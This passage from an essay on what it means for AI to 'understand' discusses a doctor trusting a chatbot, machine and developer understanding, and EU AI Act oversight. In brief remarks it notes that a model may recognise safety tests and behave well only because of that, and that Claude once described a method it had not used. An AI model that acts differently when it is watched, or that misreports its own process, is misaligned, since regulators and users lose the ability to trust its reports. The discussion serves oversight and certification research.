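Queloz and Beckmann reply to the indifferentists with their example of the doctor who consults a chatbot about a puzzling patient. Suppose she tries to decide whether to trust the chatbot's diagnosis without using the concept of understanding.

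Mathematically, the model turned her words into numbers, transformed them many times and gave a probability to each possible next token, but that description would be just as true if the diagnosis were absurd. If she calls what the model did pattern matching, she still needs to know whether it matched patterns in how the disease works or only in how people write about it. A high test score isn't enough evidence about an unusual patient, so she has to ask about the process that produced the answer.

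Her questions about this process match philosophers' definitions of understanding. If she asks whether the diagnosis would change along with the facts that matter to the disease, she is applying Woodward's test. If she asks whether it would stay the same when the wording changes and whether the model would succeed on new cases, she is asking for something like the control that Hills described. If she asks whether it fits with what the model says about the disease's course and treatment, she is asking whether the model has grasped how things are connected. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument because the doctor brings back the concept of understanding without using the word.

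The argument works against anyone who thinks there is no distinction to draw. But the doctor may only need a concept of reliability. Suppose that 90% of the cases in a test are ordinary and the model gets 99% of these right, but it gets only 59% of the unusual ones right. Its overall score is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

For an unusual patient, the doctor should care about the 59%, which is just a more specific measure of reliability. But Queloz and Beckmann point out that she can't pick out similar cases before she knows the disease, so she also needs some idea of *why* the model succeeds when it does.

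Even this doesn't require her to credit the model with understanding. A home pregnancy test detects the hormone hCG. Some rare tumours also produce hCG, so a doctor who knows how the test works can predict that it may be wrong for a patient with such a tumour, even if she has never seen such a patient. The doctor uses her knowledge of the test's mechanism to judge its reliability in a new case, and nobody thinks the test understands pregnancy.

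A medical chatbot has to answer many more questions than a pregnancy test does. The doctor may ask it what the disease is, what else to look for, and what would happen if she stopped one of the drugs. She can't check its reliability on every question beforehand. If the model uses the same knowledge of the disease for all these answers, she has a reason to trust its answer to the next question. Using the same knowledge in this way is close to what most people mean by understanding. So we need something like the concept of understanding for open-ended work, but reliability is enough when a system does one fixed task.

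It doesn't show that we need a single concept. The doctor's questions can have different answers for the same model, as when Claude added two numbers correctly and then described a method it hadn't used. She also can't inspect the model's circuits herself, but Queloz and Beckmann suggest behavioural tests that give weaker evidence, such as changing details that shouldn't change the answer and then details that should. If the model still diagnoses preeclampsia when she lists the symptoms in a different order, but not when she says the patient is a man, she has a small reason to trust it.

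### The same definitions for machines and developers

Chen and colleagues use one set of definitions for both machines and people. To apply them to developers, we treat the developer as the system and the AI model as the target. Researchers can help people understand a model by describing its internal workings, teaching them to answer what-if questions about its outputs, or showing them some of its training data, which may reveal biases. Researchers cannot yet convey a model's experiences, if it has any, to people.

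The table applies several definitions to GPT-6.2 Astra, which plays the ARC-AGI-3 games, and to the developers at OpenAI who made it.

| Understanding something means | Does Astra understand the games? | Do its developers understand Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| getting something right about it | Yes | Yes |
| having designed it | No, people designed the games | Yes, except for the weights |
| handling new and altered cases | Mostly: it scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one | Partly: developers can forecast a model's loss but not its specific abilities |
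| having an accurate internal account of how it works | Probably in part: its notes record objects and controls, but they may not show how it chooses moves | Only in part |
| having the right kind of contact with it | Yes, it learns each game by playing | Yes, they trained and tested it |
| knowing it from conscious experience | Nobody knows | They are conscious, but can't know what it is like to be Astra, if it is like anything |

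Someone who uses a single row treats machines and developers alike, but people often switch rows. For example, a person might say that Astra doesn't understand the games, because winning them also requires the right internal procedure to count as understanding, but that OpenAI understands Astra because OpenAI designed it. She could reply that different targets call for different kinds of understanding. Chen and colleagues allow for this, since understanding a programming language may not be like understanding a person. But she would then have to say why the procedure matters less for developers, when a network's procedure is one of the main things people want them to explain.

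She could also say that we need more evidence from machines than from people. When a law student does well in the bar exam, we infer that she understands the law, because people who get high marks usually have other relevant knowledge and abilities. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues warn that the same inference may not hold for it. This is a good reason to test machines more thoroughly, but it doesn't justify being lenient with developers, because people who write the training code usually can't explain the trained network.

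Other people switch rows the opposite way. They say that Astra understands the games because it wins, but that nobody understands Astra because nobody can explain all its outputs. They may hold developers to a stricter standard because people could get hurt if OpenAI misjudges Astra, whereas Astra only loses if it misjudges a game. That is a good reason to expect more of developers, just as we expect more of a surgeon than of someone who gives first aid. But it concerns what developers *ought* to know before they release a model, and we can state it without changing what "understand" means. Developers already fall short of the ability standard in the table.

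### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Chalmers suggests that we decide what we want something like understanding to do and look for whatever does that, instead of asking what it really is. Chen and colleagues make a similar suggestion for AI. If a system is a tool, we may care most about its performance. If we study it to learn about chess or the human mind, we may care more about its internal workings. If it is a therapist or companion, its history and experience may matter too.

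A hospital that wants help with diagnosis should test the system on new and altered cases, with its own doctors using it. Evidence about the model's internal workings would be most useful for rare diseases, where there are too few patients to test it on. But people with the same purpose may still define understanding differently. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist that could prescribe drugs for anxiety. People who agreed on all the facts about it might still disagree about whether to allow it, because they had different ideas of what understanding anxiety means. Conflicting definitions of fairness have already led people to different conclusions in a similar way.

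For a safety certificate, what people understand about the model matters much more than whether it understands a regulator's questions. A regulator who wants to rule out rare or hidden failures can't rely only on tests, because a model may recognise them and behave well for that reason. She also needs evidence about the procedures inside the model that the developers or independent researchers can explain.

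When people use AI for companionship, its history with them may affect whether we say it understands them. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from their conversations. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that talking to her would have put the system in the same internal state, but it has never met her. We may want to say that the therapist understands Alex and not Alex B., even though it could give both women equally good advice. Conscious experience can matter too, since people tend to value AI-generated empathy less once they know it is artificial. A lonely person who wants a companion to share her feelings might reasonably feel cheated if it has none, but this would not matter to someone who only wants advice.

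The definition of understanding should serve the user's purpose. A company that sells AI companions would prefer a definition based on performance, because it can meet that definition without showing that its product feels anything.

### When the law uses the word

People can't ban a word that appears in a law. Chalmers points out that verbal questions have serious consequences when someone must decide whether a person broke a law or kept a promise. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires companies to supply a high-risk AI system in a way that enables its overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor how it works, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

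This is mainly an ability standard, because the overseer has to know what the system can and can't do. Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. The overseer should know if it tends to underrate people with gaps in their careers, but she doesn't need to know anything about its weights. The article also says she should be able to interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. But "properly" doesn't specify how many of the software's mistakes she should be able to anticipate. If the software relies on an LLM, even the LLM's developers may discover some of its limitations only after release.

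The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and a way for Brussels to buy time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the deadline for standalone high-risk systems, which include hiring software, moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, but their human oversight duties stayed the same. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the whole Act will take effect.

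### One definition or several

Chen and colleagues don't choose between the definitions, and their scheme allows for pluralism, the view that "understanding" has several legitimate senses. Chalmers thinks this should be the default view of most philosophical terms, because we use one word for several jobs and different things do them best. Even the narrower debate about whether language models grasp meaning has many possible positions. Søgaard sorts them by whether they attribute meaning to LLMs, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both, and by the kind of meaning and its source. These four two-way choices allow 16 combinations, but he identifies five standard positions.

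The best argument for a single definition is that people usually hear the word "understand" without any definition. If a company tells a patient that its chatbot understands medicine, she will probably assume that, like a doctor, it can explain a treatment, apply it and notice its own mistakes. An LLM can have some of these abilities and lack others. Chalmers accepts that the usual meaning of a word affects which questions people ask and which conclusions they draw, so it can be worth arguing about what a word *should* mean. He sees the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet this way.

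Queloz and Beckmann offer a single definition for LLMs, on which a model understands what it is doing when sound circuitry controls its output. They hope companies may one day certify this for particular tasks in the reports they publish with new models. Such a certificate would mean little if each company could choose its own definition of "understand". But Queloz and Beckmann's definition would be little help to a widow looking for a companion who knows what grief is like, because a model could meet it without feeling anything.

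Pluralism is better for research, provided that people who say a model understands something also say which sense they mean. Fixing one definition beforehand is better when someone has to give a single verdict, as with a licence or a safety certificate, though different certificates can use different definitions. Doctors already use "fit" this way. The same person can be fit to drive a car but unfit to fly an airliner, and the rules for each licence state what it requires.
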